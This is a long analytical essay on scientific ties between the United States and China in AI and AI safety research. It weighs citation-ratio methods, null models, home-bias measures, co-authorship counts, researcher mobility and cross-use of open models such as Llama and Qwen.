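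Of the 28 groups, 20 are at universities, and Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, co-authored about one paper in ten, according to EconoTimes. Cognitive Revolution contrasts this with the United States, where independent nonprofits do much of the work that Chinese universities do. University researchers need publications for their careers, while a nonprofit or a company can publish its findings in a blog post or a technical report that never enters a bibliometric database. If American safety researchers publish outside these databases more often than Chinese researchers do, paper counts understate American output more than Chinese output.

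Concordia AI has less evidence on quality than on quantity. Its 2024 report found that 8 of the 11 groups had a leading safety researcher who had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a major conference, or who ranked in the top 2% of their field in a citation-based index from Stanford. Concordia AI inferred that the groups' safety work was likely to be good, but called these measures "incomplete and lagging". The index ran only to the end of 2022, so it predates the papers in the database. The evidence shows that established scientists had moved into frontier safety research, which matters for the field's standing in China, but it doesn't show whether anyone used their safety papers.

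### Citations from unknown readers

ETO's averages measure how often the safety articles themselves are cited but, like any total of citations received, they don't show which country's papers cited them or what those papers were about. Many of the citations may come from outside safety research. ETO counts explainability as safety, so if a European hospital team cites an American method for explaining a model's decisions, that citation adds as much to the American average as one from a Beijing laboratory that uses the method to study deception in chatbots.

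## Citations between the two countries

The studies that record the countries of both citing and cited papers cover AI as a whole, one AI conference, one branch of AI, or all of science. None covers AI safety separately.

Most of them compare the citations they count with an expected number. Written as a formula, the observed-to-expected ratio for references from country A to country B is:

R(A→B) = (A's references to B ÷ all of A's references) ÷ (B's papers ÷ all papers available to cite)

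The first fraction only takes counting, but the second requires deciding which papers A's authors could have cited, and studies often disagree because they decide this differently. Both fractions also have to cover the same countries. If A's total includes references to Canadian work but the list of available papers leaves Canada out, the ratios will be too low.

### Ten years of NeurIPS papers

The most direct comparison for AI is *One Venue, Two Conferences* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2022), a short workshop paper about the NeurIPS conference. It started with the 9,460 papers from the 2012 to 2021 conferences, so its results describe the field before ChatGPT. It used reference lists from Semantic Scholar and authors' institutions from AMiner, a database run by a Chinese company.

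AMiner had no record of any author for 4,038 of the papers. Zhao and colleagues then removed papers from the laboratories of multinationals such as Google, Microsoft and Tencent, whose authors rarely say which office they work in. They also removed papers from outside the United States, China and Europe, and papers with authors in more than one of these regions. That left 1,792 papers, 19% of the original set. About 60% were American, 34% Chinese and 6% European.

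The table compares each country's share of the references with its share of the dataset. The two columns of ratios are calculated from the published percentages.

| References | Share of the citing country's references | Cited country's share of the dataset | Simple ratio | Ratio within the two countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Chinese to American papers | 34% | 60% | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| From American to Chinese papers | 9% | 34% | 0.26 | 0.50 |
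| From American to American papers | 41% | 60% | 0.68 | 1.28 |
| From Chinese to Chinese papers | 21% | 34% | 0.62 | 1.06 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that each side under-cites the other, and the simple ratios of 0.57 and 0.26 seem to support this. But by the same measure both countries also under-cite themselves, so the ratios are not a sensible measure of preference. The ratios are low because their denominators don't match. The three regions make up the whole dataset but receive less than 70% of the references. The rest presumably go to company laboratories, other countries and papers whose authors AMiner doesn't list.

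The last column corrects for this by counting only American and Chinese papers. With this correction, Chinese papers cite American work almost exactly in proportion to its share of the dataset, while American papers cite Chinese work half as much as expected.

That conclusion depends on the 34% figure, which is probably too high. Zhao and colleagues report that Chinese institutions produced 13.6% of all NeurIPS papers in 2020 and 17.5% in 2021, although those counts treat American multinationals as American wherever their researchers work. AMiner probably covers Chinese authors better than others, so Chinese papers were less likely to be excluded. Many of the cited papers are also older than the citing ones or come from other venues, and China's share of AI research used to be smaller.

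If the papers available to cite were actually 80% American and 20% Chinese, the American ratio for Chinese work would rise to 0.90, close to proportional. The Chinese ratio for American work would fall to 0.77, and Chinese papers would cite Chinese work at 1.9 times the expected rate. The neglect would then seem to be mostly on the Chinese side, even though the citations themselves had not changed.

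One comparison doesn't depend on the baseline. American papers make about 4.6 references to American work for each reference to Chinese work (41/9), and Chinese papers make about 1.6 (34/21). The first figure is 2.8 times the second. If AMiner recognizes Chinese authors more easily, it inflates the Chinese references in both sets of papers and barely changes the 2.8 ratio. The NeurIPS data are therefore good evidence that the two communities were separate in their citations, but they can't show which community was responsible for the separation.

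Even the 2.8 figure needs some caution. China's share of the conference was growing, so its papers are probably newer on average and had more Chinese work available to cite. Excluding joint papers also removes the researchers most likely to cite both sides. On the other hand, Zhao and colleagues point out that some American laboratories consist largely of Chinese students. If those laboratories cite more Chinese work than other American ones, the figures understate the divide between the two research communities. Zhao and colleagues didn't measure whether Chinese graduates of American universities keep citing American work after they go home.

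### Two million papers and a null model

Gallo and colleagues used OpenAlex to collect almost 2 million AI papers from 1990 to 2021, rather than relying on a single conference. They also collected 1.2 million papers from other fields that cited the AI papers. For each publication year, they built a network of countries, with each link weighted by the number of citations between the two countries.

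They then needed an expected weight for every link. Their null model keeps two totals for each country: the number of other countries it exchanges citations with, and the total number of citations it gives and receives. Many networks would match those totals. The maximum-entropy method assigns a probability to every possible network, making the probabilities as even as possible while matching each country's totals on average. This avoids building in any pattern that the totals don't require.

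Gallo and colleagues drew 500 random networks a year from this distribution. For each pair of countries, the average over the 500 networks is the expected number of citations, and the standard deviation measures how much the number varies by chance. The z-score combines them:

z = (observed citations − expected citations) ÷ standard deviation

A z-score of 0 means two countries exchange as many citations as their totals predict, and a negative score means they exchange fewer. The score for the United States and China was negative and fell further between 2000 and 2021.

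Raw citations between the two countries grew throughout, and since 2008 no other pair of countries has exchanged more. But the expected number grew faster, because China's output and its citations to and from the rest of the world were rising quickly. The growth in raw citations is therefore not evidence that American and Chinese AI research were growing closer.

The z-score is easy to misread because even a large shortfall in citations gives a small value. Under the model's formula, each extra citation between two countries multiplies the probability by the same factor, slightly below 1, which makes the standard deviation almost as large as the average. For a pair that exchanges thousands of citations, z is therefore close to the observed-to-expected ratio minus 1. If the United States and China exchanged 30% fewer citations than expected, z would be about −0.3, and even with no citations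 at all it could hardly fall below −1. The main model can be used to track whether the shortfall is growing, but not to show that it is significant by the usual threshold of two standard deviations below the average.

This makes the checks with other null models more important than usual. In one, Gallo and colleagues used a regression to remove the variation caused by differences in the countries' totals between random networks, and the divergence became stronger.

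The other check rewires the real network. A computer picks two citations, say one from China to the United States and one from France to Germany, and swaps their targets, so that China cites Germany and France cites the United States. After many swaps the network is random, but every country still gives and receives exactly as many citations as before. This method also showed the two countries diverging. However, nobody knows how many swaps are enough, and the computer rarely accepts swaps on heavy links. The American–Chinese link is the heaviest, so it probably stays too close to its real value, which would make the shortfall look smaller than it is. Some results for other countries changed with the method. For example, France and Israel converged with both the United States and China in the main model, but with only one of them after rewiring.

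When American and Chinese authors cite foreign work, they cite each other's less than the totals predict. This isn't another measure of home bias, because the networks contain only links between different countries. Rivalry between the two governments isn't necessarily the reason, since most of the largest producers of AI papers moved apart from one another over the same period, including the largest ones within Europe, though Britain and Germany drew closer to the United States.

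The z-scores also can't show one-sided dependence, because Gallo and colleagues added the citations in both directions before comparing them with the model. If American papers cited Chinese ones 900 times and Chinese papers cited American ones 100 times, the score would be the same as if the numbers were reversed or each side cited the other 500 times. The rewiring method keeps track of direction, so an analyst could use it to score each flow separately.

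### Home bias or foreign neglect

*Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* found that Chinese AI papers received at least half of their citations from within China, while American papers received less than half of theirs from within the US. The study covers 712,878 publications from 2000 to 2019 in DBLP, a computer science bibliography, and its figures imply that each country wrote about a fifth of them. Chinese authors therefore cited Chinese work at least roughly 2.8 times as often as China's share of publications would predict. The equivalent ratio for American authors was below about 2.5, so the gap between the countries could be small.

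Home bias is easier to study in science as a whole, where the datasets are larger. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2024), in *Paper Tiger?*, analyzed 3.75 million articles that 461 leading journals published between 2000 and 2021. They define a country's home bias as a difference:

home bias = home share of the citations it receives − its share of the world's papers

Chinese articles received 57.2% of their citations from China, which wrote 14.9% of the world's papers. The difference between these shares, 42.3 percentage points, is China's home bias. The American home bias was 15.9 points (37.1% minus 21.2%). China had the largest home bias of any major country in 18 of the 20 fields, including computer science. The study excludes conference proceedings, so it misses much of AI research.

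In *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*, Deng, Ma and Liu (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion about science as a whole. They reshuffled the references in a network of about 45 million publications from 1980 to 2025, preserving each paper's reference and citation counts and the publication years on both ends of every citation. Compared with this null model, Chinese authors still cited Chinese work more than expected, but the ratio of actual to expected citations had fallen steadily for about fifteen years. By the same measure, China's home bias was no stronger than that of other major countries.

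The disagreement is partly due to how home bias is calculated. If a country grows from 5% of the world's papers to 25% while the home share of its citations rises from 25% to 50%, its home bias rises from 20 to 25 percentage points when measured as a difference, but falls from 5 to 2 when measured as a ratio. The ratio tends to fall as a country grows because the home share can't exceed 100%, so some of the decline that Deng and colleagues report may not reflect a change in citation habits.

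Timing probably explains the rest. The 42.3-point figure is based on China's average share of the world's papers over two decades, but most Chinese papers appeared late in that period, when many more of the world's authors were Chinese. Even without home bias, a Chinese article from 2018 could be expected to get far more than 14.9% of its citations from China. Deng and colleagues allow for this by fixing the publication years, so their estimate of the size of China's home bias is better.

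Chinese papers can receive a high share of their citations from China either because Chinese authors favor domestic papers or because foreign authors ignore them. Reference lists can help separate these explanations because they depend only on the choices of a country's own authors. When Qiu and colleagues calculated home bias from references instead, China's was about average. This result appears only in a footnote and an appendix chart, but it weakens their suggestion that China's figures reflect deference to powerful colleagues and the exchange of favors. If Chinese authors favor domestic papers about as much as authors elsewhere do, a shortage of foreign citations must account for much of the difference between China's home share of citations received and other countries'.

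Some evidence also supports their suggestion. They found that, among articles by leading chemists, domestic citations in strongly home-biased countries came from closely related papers less often than the pattern elsewhere would predict. Such citations might be courtesies, but there can also be good scientific reasons to cite work from a different subfield.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations*, measured each direction separately. They used 39 million publications from 2000 to 2022, again from all of science and limited to journal articles. Their model predicts the citations from one city's papers to another's:

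expected citations = overall rate × effect of age × papers in the citing city × papers in the cited city × citability of the cited city × country preference ÷ effect of distance

Citability represents how well a city's papers attract citations from anywhere. Including it in the model should keep a strong university's effect from being counted as a national preference. The country preference is the remaining effect, which can differ by direction, and each citing country's preferences average to neutral.

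Researchers in both countries strongly preferred to cite work from their own country. Chinese researchers also had a clear preference for American work, while American researchers had almost none for Chinese work. On the model's scale, a preference near zero means that Americans cite Chinese work about as much as they cite the average foreign country's, after allowing for its quantity and citability. Other countries as a group cited Chinese work less than the model predicted, though this shortfall shrank over the period.

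These results support the reading of the NeurIPS data in which American researchers account for most of the neglect, but they come from journals in every field. *Geographic Citation Gaps in NLP Research* (Rungta, Singh and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence from within AI. It examines natural language processing, the branch of AI that produced today's chatbots, and finds that authors in the five countries with the most papers cited very little work from China, India, Spain or Italy. Low citation is therefore not limited to China or to rivals of the United States.

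### Why American papers cite less Chinese work

The usual explanations for citation patterns are a paper's quality and age, which affect how attractive it is to readers everywhere, and topic, language and social ties, whose effects depend on who is reading.

American AI papers were of higher quality than Chinese ones, at least as measured by citations. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* found that American papers reached the most-cited fifth of the literature at one and a half to two times the expected rate in most years, while Chinese papers rose from half the expected rate to about the expected rate. This difference helps explain why authors in both countries cite so much American work, but not why American authors at NeurIPS preferred American work 2.8 times as strongly as Chinese authors did, since both groups were choosing from the same papers.

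The best test of the other explanations comes from chemistry. In *Who stands on the shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?* (2025), Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay asked whether American chemists cite Chinese articles less than equally good articles from other foreign countries. In the raw data, Chinese articles received 48% fewer American citations. The gap was 34% among articles from the same year, and 24% among articles from the same year and journal. So the articles' age explains a good part of the raw gap, and their journals, a rough sign of quality, explain some more.

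Journals publish articles of varying quality, so the researchers also ran a stricter comparison. They matched 6,905 articles by leading chemists in China with 9,287 by leading chemists in other countries. Matched articles had the same journal and year, teams of similar size, lead researchers who had earned their doctorates at about the same time, and similar numbers of citations from outside the United States. A text-matching algorithm listed later American articles on closely related subjects, which gave 188,753 pairs in which the American article could plausibly have cited the earlier one. It did so in 3.2% of the pairs. For Chinese articles, the rate was lower by 28% of that figure. No other leading country in chemistry had a significantly lower rate, and Swiss and German articles had higher rates.

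Topic is unlikely to explain the discount, because the articles in each pair are about similar things. Controlling for the subfields in which each country specializes didn't shrink the discount. Language is also an unlikely cause, because all the articles were in English-language journals and researchers in English-speaking countries received no more American citations than others. Geographic distance made no difference.

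Prejudice against Chinese people also explains the discount poorly. Forty of the chemists had Chinese names but worked outside mainland China, and American authors didn't cite them less. The discount also wasn't significantly larger in subfields with retracted articles, although it should have been if Americans were avoiding Chinese work because of research scandals.

The discount was less than half as large for Chinese chemists who had trained in the United States, and American authors with Chinese names showed no clear discount. Qiu and colleagues conclude that most American chemists are probably just less aware of Chinese research, because they don't belong to the networks through which news of it travels. The study can't rule out hostility toward Chinese institutions, as opposed to Chinese people, because its sample included no foreign researchers working in China.

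Even within chemistry, the 28% figure may not hold for all citations. Only 14% of the American articles that actually cited the matched articles were on the algorithm's lists, so the figure describes citations between closely related papers. The discount doesn't seem to come only from academic citation habits, since American patents also cited Chinese chemistry less, by 30% to 42% depending on the comparison.

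Nobody seems to have repeated this test on AI papers, so the evidence there is more indirect. Zhao and colleagues think topics explain part of the divide at NeurIPS. For example, tracking many people or objects through video is a popular subject in China, but many North American researchers avoid it because of concerns about surveillance. China has also had little presence at the main conference on fairness. But they also give examples of general-purpose methods that spread mostly within one region, even though they aren't tied to a topic that Americans avoid. Deep Forests, an alternative to neural networks from Nanjing University, had over 600 citations, mostly from China. PCANet, a method for classifying images from a laboratory in Singapore, had 1,200, largely from China and its neighbors.

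The history of the field also gives reason to doubt that differences in topic are the main barrier to citation between the two countries. Ish, Lohn and Curriden (2019), in *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China*, counted keywords in AI papers and found that China's mix of topics in the 2000s resembled the American mix of the 1990s. After 2010 the two became much more similar. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* found a similar lag, which averaged 5.6 years in the 2000s and disappeared by 2018. If topic were the main barrier, citations between the countries should have caught up with the expected level as the lag closed, but Gallo and colleagues found them falling further below it. Topics could still have diverged at a finer level than keywords capture, since two papers on "reinforcement learning" may address unrelated problems.

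Language matters more for some kinds of AI research than for others. In 2019, Ish and colleagues found 4,365 machine learning articles with a Chinese affiliation in Scopus, an international database, while a search for the Chinese term for machine learning in a Chinese database returned 10,733. Few American authors could have read the articles in the Chinese database. But NeurIPS papers are all in English, and the separation there was still large. Any effect of language at the conference would have to come through conversation and talks. Zhao and colleagues mention a prominent professor who advised students to skip talks by Chinese authors, saying the talks would be poor or hard to follow.

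That anecdote and their observation that Chinese researchers at the conferences often talk and eat separately from Americans and Europeans fit the chemists' pattern of missing ties, but they are thin evidence for a whole field. AI researchers post much of their work online before publication, where anyone can find it, so personal contacts may matter less to them than to chemists. But with thousands of new papers to choose from, they may rely more on colleagues to tell them what to read.

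Politics could also affect citations, apparently differently in each country. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024), which covers science in general, found that as tensions between the governments grew, scientists in China cited American research less, while American citations of Chinese work stayed the same on average. The paper attributes the changes it found to a climate of perceived hostility, because formal policies alone couldn't account for them.

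## Papers written by American and Chinese authors together

In chemistry, missing personal ties seem to explain much of why Americans under-cite Chinese work, and joint papers are the easiest of these ties to count. Co-authors often share data, code and half-finished ideas, and learn things from each other that are never published, while citing a paper requires none of this. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) uses co-authorship instead of citations for a similar reason, and also because citations are noisy and have a direction. Co-authorship suits a study of whether two communities are separate, but a study of dependence needs citations because their direction shows which side draws on the other.

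Whole counting adds every reference in a joint paper to both countries' rows, which makes the two countries' citation habits look more alike than they are. In the invented field's table, 20% of American references went to Chinese work and 50% of Chinese references went to American work. If the field gained joint papers with 150 references in total, 90 to American papers and 60 to Chinese ones, the American share going to Chinese work would rise to 22.6% (260 of 1,150), and the Chinese share going to American work would rise to 52.3% (340 of 650).

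References between joint papers have a larger effect. When one joint paper cites another, whole counting records four citations, one within each country and one in each direction between them. A team in Boston and Beijing that cites its own previous paper therefore adds to both flows. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem at NeurIPS by leaving out joint papers. Giving joint papers their own row and column in the citation table would also avoid it and keep the information.

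### Joint papers at NeurIPS

The most recent count covers all of AI at a single conference. In January 2026, WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI Than You Think* reported that 141 of 5,290 papers at NeurIPS 2025 had authors at both American and Chinese institutions, compared with 134 of 4,497 the year before. Joint papers rose by 5% while total papers rose by 18%, so the joint share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%. WIRED describes the level as fairly constant, which is reasonable because chance would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time if the underlying rate had not changed.

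Will Knight, who wrote the article, used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for much of the work. Knight wrote a script to download the papers, and Codex wrote another to search each paper's author field for American and Chinese institutions. After much trial and error, Knight checked as many of the results as possible by hand, but the article gives no error rate.

Searching for institutions by name can miscount papers. There is a Northeastern University in Boston and another in Shenyang, and NYU Shanghai is in China despite the "NYU" in its name. An author with posts in both countries can make a paper look joint even if everyone who worked on it was in the same place. Reading through the hits catches papers that the script wrongly counted but not those it missed, because they are scattered among thousands of others. The true number is therefore probably above 141. Since the increase was only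 seven papers, a few mistakes in either year could erase or double it.

The yearly totals may not be comparable either. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026) gives 5,823 accepted papers for the same 2025 conference, 533 more than WIRED's total. WIRED may have included part of the conference in 2024 and left it out in 2025. If so, and if the same share of the missing papers was joint, the full 2025 conference had about 155 joint papers, and the number grew by 16% instead of 5%. The share would still be 2.7%.

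Whether 2.7% is a lot depends on the baseline. The Carnegie Endowment sampled more than 10,000 of the conference's authors and found 41% working in China and 34% in the United States. If teams of five had formed at random from that pool, about 80% would have had members in both countries. Because most people write papers with colleagues who work nearby, a more useful baseline considers only the papers that researchers write with somebody abroad.

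### The largest pair, and still below expectation

Gallo and colleagues built such a baseline for all of AI, using the null model they also applied to citations. In the collaboration network, each link is the number of papers that researchers in two countries wrote together in a year. They use France to show why raw counts mislead. In 2021, researchers in France wrote 198 papers with colleagues in Italy and 52 with colleagues in Tunisia, but these made up about 5% of Italy's international collaborations and almost 15% of Tunisia's.

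As with citations, American and Chinese authors have written more AI papers together since 2008 than authors from any other pair of countries, but fewer than the two countries' totals predict, and the shortfall grew between 2000 and 2021. From 2017 to 2021, the United States had significantly more joint papers than expected with 46 countries, and China with 17, mostly neighbors and old partners such as Pakistan. The United States and China did not have significantly more than expected with each other.

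The United States and China can publish a large and growing number of joint papers while still working together less than their size predicts. WIRED's headline is compatible with this, because "than you think" compares the number of joint papers with what readers expect of two archrivals. Other positive accounts also rely on raw numbers. MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, cites 64,325 joint AI publications between 2010 and 2021, nearly three times as many as the next pair, the United States and Britain. The National's *Chart of the week* (2025) presents a count of more than 46,000 over a decade as evidence against talk of a tech war. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which supplied that count, also found that joint AI papers rose by about 3% from 2020 to 2021 while US–China research collaboration overall was falling.

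As with citations, the shortfall may have causes other than rivalry. Britain, Germany, France and Italy also have significant ties with smaller European neighbors but not with one another. Large producers may need foreign partners less because they have so many potential partners at home, in which case two of them would write fewer papers together than the model predicts even if their governments got along. It is harder to explain the shortfall's growth this way, although China's growth into a large producer might account for some of it. The data end in 2021, so they can't show how the later chip export controls or the rush into language models affected collaboration.

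Movva, Balachandar and colleagues (2023), in *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research*, cover part of that later period and look at institutions instead of countries. They collected 16,979 papers on language models posted online between January 2018 and September 2023. The 20 institutions with the most papers were all American or Chinese. Excluding Microsoft, pairs of American institutions on the list wrote an average of 6.2 papers together, pairs of Chinese institutions wrote 7.6, and pairs with one American and one Chinese institution wrote 1.1. Among these mixed pairs, Tsinghua and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign wrote the most papers together, with five.

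Microsoft worked with universities in both countries, so it appears to connect them. But a paper by its Beijing laboratory and Tsinghua would count as a US–China collaboration even though both institutions are in Beijing. Movva and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know how much the two countries collaborate in computer science generally. Their list includes no institutions from a third country, so their figures can't show whether American institutions work more closely with British or Canadian ones than with Chinese ones.

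### Do joint papers have more influence?

Joint papers are a small share of the literature, but if they are unusually influential, they could carry a larger share of the knowledge that crosses between the countries. In *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (2024), AlShebli, Memon and colleagues tested whether joint papers have more impact, using 5.4 million papers from all of AI published between 2000 and 2021. They assigned each paper to the country of its last author, who usually runs the laboratory. They compared joint papers with papers from the same year that had the same team size and last-author institution, but no co-author from the other country.

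Throughout the period, papers led from China received more citations in their first two years if they had American co-authors. For papers led from the United States, Chinese co-authors made no difference in the first decade, but in the last five years papers with Chinese co-authors also received significantly more citations than matched papers without them. The advantage was larger in AI than in any of seven other areas of computer science.

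AlShebli and colleagues compared joint papers with other papers that had the same last author, and the joint papers still had an advantage. The advantage therefore isn't simply due to better laboratory heads finding it easier to attract partners abroad. It could still come from differences between projects, because a professor may save the most promising idea, or the best student, for a collaboration with a famous group overseas.

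Joint papers also have two home audiences. When an American paper has a co-author in Shanghai, the co-author's colleagues notice it and may cite it even if it is no better than other papers. AlShebli et al. tried to exclude home citations by counting only citations from outside the country that led the paper. For an American-led paper, this method removes the American citations but keeps the Chinese ones, including those from the co-author's colleagues. To exclude both home audiences, they would have had to count only citations from third countries.

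Their conference data are less open to this objection. Joint papers were more likely than others to appear at five leading AI conferences, where reviewers aren't told who wrote a paper. But this comparison uses plain percentages without matching, so the best teams may again have been more likely to collaborate. There is good evidence that joint papers do better, but fairly weak evidence that collaboration is the reason.

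The partners also seem to benefit unequally. American researchers' papers with Chinese partners had more impact than their papers with partners from any other main collaborating country. Chinese researchers' papers with Americans had less impact than their papers with partners in India, South Korea, Australia, Britain or Canada. AlShebli and colleagues suggest that the United States might therefore lose more than China if the two stopped working together, but they describe this analysis as exploratory.

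### Researchers who move

Many joint papers come from people who have worked in both countries. AlShebli and colleagues found that after AI scientists moved from the United States to China, 54% of their papers had an American co-author, compared with 3% for similar scientists in China who hadn't made the move. For scientists who moved the other way, 42% of papers had a co-author in China, compared with 1.5%. Among those who went to China, the share fell from 57% just after the move to about 36% ten years later. Among those who went to the United States, it rose from 45% to 51%.

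A joint US–China paper is often a sign that one author moved between the two countries and kept working with a former adviser or student. They may have begun exchanging knowledge years earlier, when they shared an affiliation and their papers counted for only one country.

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, tracked researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions, whom affiliation data do not distinguish from their colleagues. In a sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019, 100 had taken their undergraduate degrees in China, which the study uses as a rough sign of origin, and were working or studying at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

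Papers that the 87 researchers write with American colleagues or with each other count as purely American, even if the authors read Chinese and hear about new work in Beijing from former classmates. Co-authorship data therefore omit some of the contact between the two research communities.

The ten who left may matter more than their number suggests. Five became professors at leading Chinese universities, where they can pass on what they learned to students who have never lived abroad. Another, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, wrote widely cited papers there, and returned to China to found Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

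Sheehan and Zhuang followed people who were already in the United States in 2019, so their figures are weak evidence about newer graduates, more of whom are staying in China. According to the Carnegie Endowment, 69% of the Chinese-origin authors at NeurIPS 2025 worked in China, up from 57% in 2022. If joint papers depend on people who have moved to the United States, fewer may be written in ten years, even without new restrictions on collaboration.

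New restrictions could also change the counts directly. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the foundation that runs NeurIPS announced it would not review or publish papers from institutions under American sanctions or trade restrictions. The foundation quickly reversed the policy after a backlash from Chinese researchers, according to Knight and Yang's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* (2026). If the policy had stayed, joint papers with those institutions would have disappeared from the conference, and a count like WIRED's would have fallen even if the same people had kept working together and published elsewhere.

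### Joint papers on AI safety

Nobody seems to have published a headline count of joint American–Chinese papers on AI safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory doesn't give one in its Almanac, though its cross-border dataset should contain the yearly numbers. Concordia AI's published figures don't count joint papers separately, though readers could presumably use its database to count those with American co-authors.

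There could be enough joint papers to affect the national totals. If 2.7% of safety papers were joint, as at NeurIPS in 2025, they would account for about 1,500 of the roughly 56,000 safety articles from 2019 to 2024. That would be 13% of the articles credited to the United States and 22% of those credited to China. The real rate could easily be half or twice the 2.7% assumed here.

The best evidence on co-authorship in AI safety compares research fields, not countries. Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers on safety or ethics at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labeled each author a safety researcher, an ethics researcher or a mixture of the two, and mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. They report that 83.1% of the co-authorship links connect authors within the same field.

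The 83.1% figure probably describes specialists only. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links stay within their own group. The three percentages are exactly consistent if the calculation excludes mixed authors, who make up 51% of the network. If subject made no difference, about half of the specialists' links would stay within a group, so 83.1% is still a strong separation, but it overstates how divided the whole field is.

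Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect safety and ethics researchers. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two groups. The figure was still 53% when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of this concentration comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few prolific authors connect everybody.

The study has no breakdown by country, but it suggests that an analyst could mistake a gap between subjects for a gap between countries. China has had little presence at the main conference on fairness, one of the twelve. If American authors write most of the ethics papers, many of them will have few Chinese colleagues in their specialty to work with. A count using ETO's broad definition, which counts both subjects as safety, would then show fewer joint papers than expected even if nationality and politics had no effect.

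An analyst could check this with the same network by adding each author's country, shuffling the countries among authors who work on the same subject, and counting the links between American and Chinese authors in each shuffled version. If the real network had about as many of these links, the division between safety and ethics would be enough to explain the shortage of joint papers. If it had far fewer, some barrier between the two countries would have to be keeping safety researchers apart.

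## Use of the other country's open models, datasets and code

A Shanghai AI Lab paper introducing AgentDoG, a system that monitors AI agents for unsafe behavior, depends on American work in more than one way. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), the researchers released versions of the monitor based on two families of open models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. They also compared it with two closed American models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Like almost every paper, it presumably also cites other American work as background.

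Without access to American models, the team would have lost two comparisons and the Llama version of the monitor, but none of its background references.

A reference can mean that the authors mention a work, compare their own against it, or build on it. Some papers don't fit neatly into any of these categories. *The State of AI Safety in China* lists a study in which researchers from Tsinghua and the company RealAI attacked Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V with altered images. The study required these models but didn't build anything out of them. The large studies of model use count such tests, and ordinary comparisons, as use. "Use" here therefore means that the authors ran somebody's model, data or code, and "building on" means that it became part of what they made.

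### How studies detect use

One method is to classify the purpose of each citation. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) did this for 1.4 million citations of 1,629 AI models in 522,248 papers from all of science. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, used three sentences of context to label each citation as background, use of the cited model as it was, or customization (further training of the cited model). Customization is the closest of the three to building on a work.

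Over the last five years of the data, about 260 papers cited a model for every 100 that used or customized one, so citation counts overstated use and customization by 160%.

The typical error of this method is a false positive, and it grows with the length of the paper. GPT-4.1-mini wrongly labeled 2.8% of background citations as use and 1.8% as customization, or 4.6% together. Trišović and colleagues count a paper as a user if at least one of its citations gets either label. If the errors are independent, a paper with n background citations and no real use has this chance of being counted anyway:

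P(false positive) = 1 − (1 − 0.046)ⁿ

The chance of an error is 13% for a paper with three model citations and 38% for one with ten. Trišović and colleagues estimate these errors and subtract them. They found that without this correction, language models would overstate adoption by 22% and customization by 124%. An uncorrected comparison of two countries could be wrong just because one country's authors cite models more often per paper.

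The method also misses real use. Authors may cite a model in the introduction but not in the later passage where they describe running it, and the classifier does not process that passage.

Searching the full text for names avoids that problem. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million papers from all fields for the names of language models and found a match in 339,787. A classifier then removed names that meant something else, such as "solar", which usually refers to the sun rather than the model SOLAR. A second classifier removed models that the authors only mentioned, and a third removed disclosures of chatbot use for tasks such as polishing prose. That left 167,451 papers, about half of the original matches.

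The second classifier agreed with its training labels on 89% of passages. Descriptions of another team's experiments are hard for it to classify because they can read much like descriptions of a paper's own. A dictionary also misses any model that isn't in it, and Dunivin acknowledges that it may miss unusual transliterations, which would mostly affect Chinese names. Datasets would be even harder to find this way because some well-known safety datasets, such as ETHICS, BOLD and BAD, are named with ordinary English words, so a search for them would return many unrelated passages.

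About three fifths of the papers that cited a model in Trišović and colleagues' study did not use it, compared with about a quarter of the papers that named a model in Dunivin's. Part of the gap must come from the choice of models, because Trišović and colleagues include decade-old image models that researchers often cite as history. The rest probably comes from the rules for counting use. Dunivin checks every passage that names a model and counts the paper as using it if any passage describes use, whereas Trišović and colleagues check only passages with a citation and deliberately err on the low side.

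Having people read the methods sections is the slowest approach. It should also be the most accurate, though readers disagree about borderline cases and can't find what authors left out. It is feasible for AI safety. Concordia AI reports that its database held over 700 Chinese papers by November 2025, and reading them all at 20 minutes each would take about 230 hours. A matching set of American papers would have to come from another source.

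### Llama and Qwen at NeurIPS 2025

The best-known count of each country's use of the other's models is WIRED's analysis of papers from NeurIPS 2025, a conference that covers all of AI. WIRED found Llama in 106 papers with authors at Chinese institutions and Qwen in 63 papers with authors at American ones.

If the two countries had about the same number of papers at the conference, which is uncertain, Chinese authors used Llama 1.7 times as often as American authors used Qwen. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the affiliations on every accepted paper but describes the two countries' share only as substantial. If the two countries' papers divided like the authors in the Carnegie Endowment's sample, with 41% in China and 34% in the United States, the ratio would fall to 1.4.

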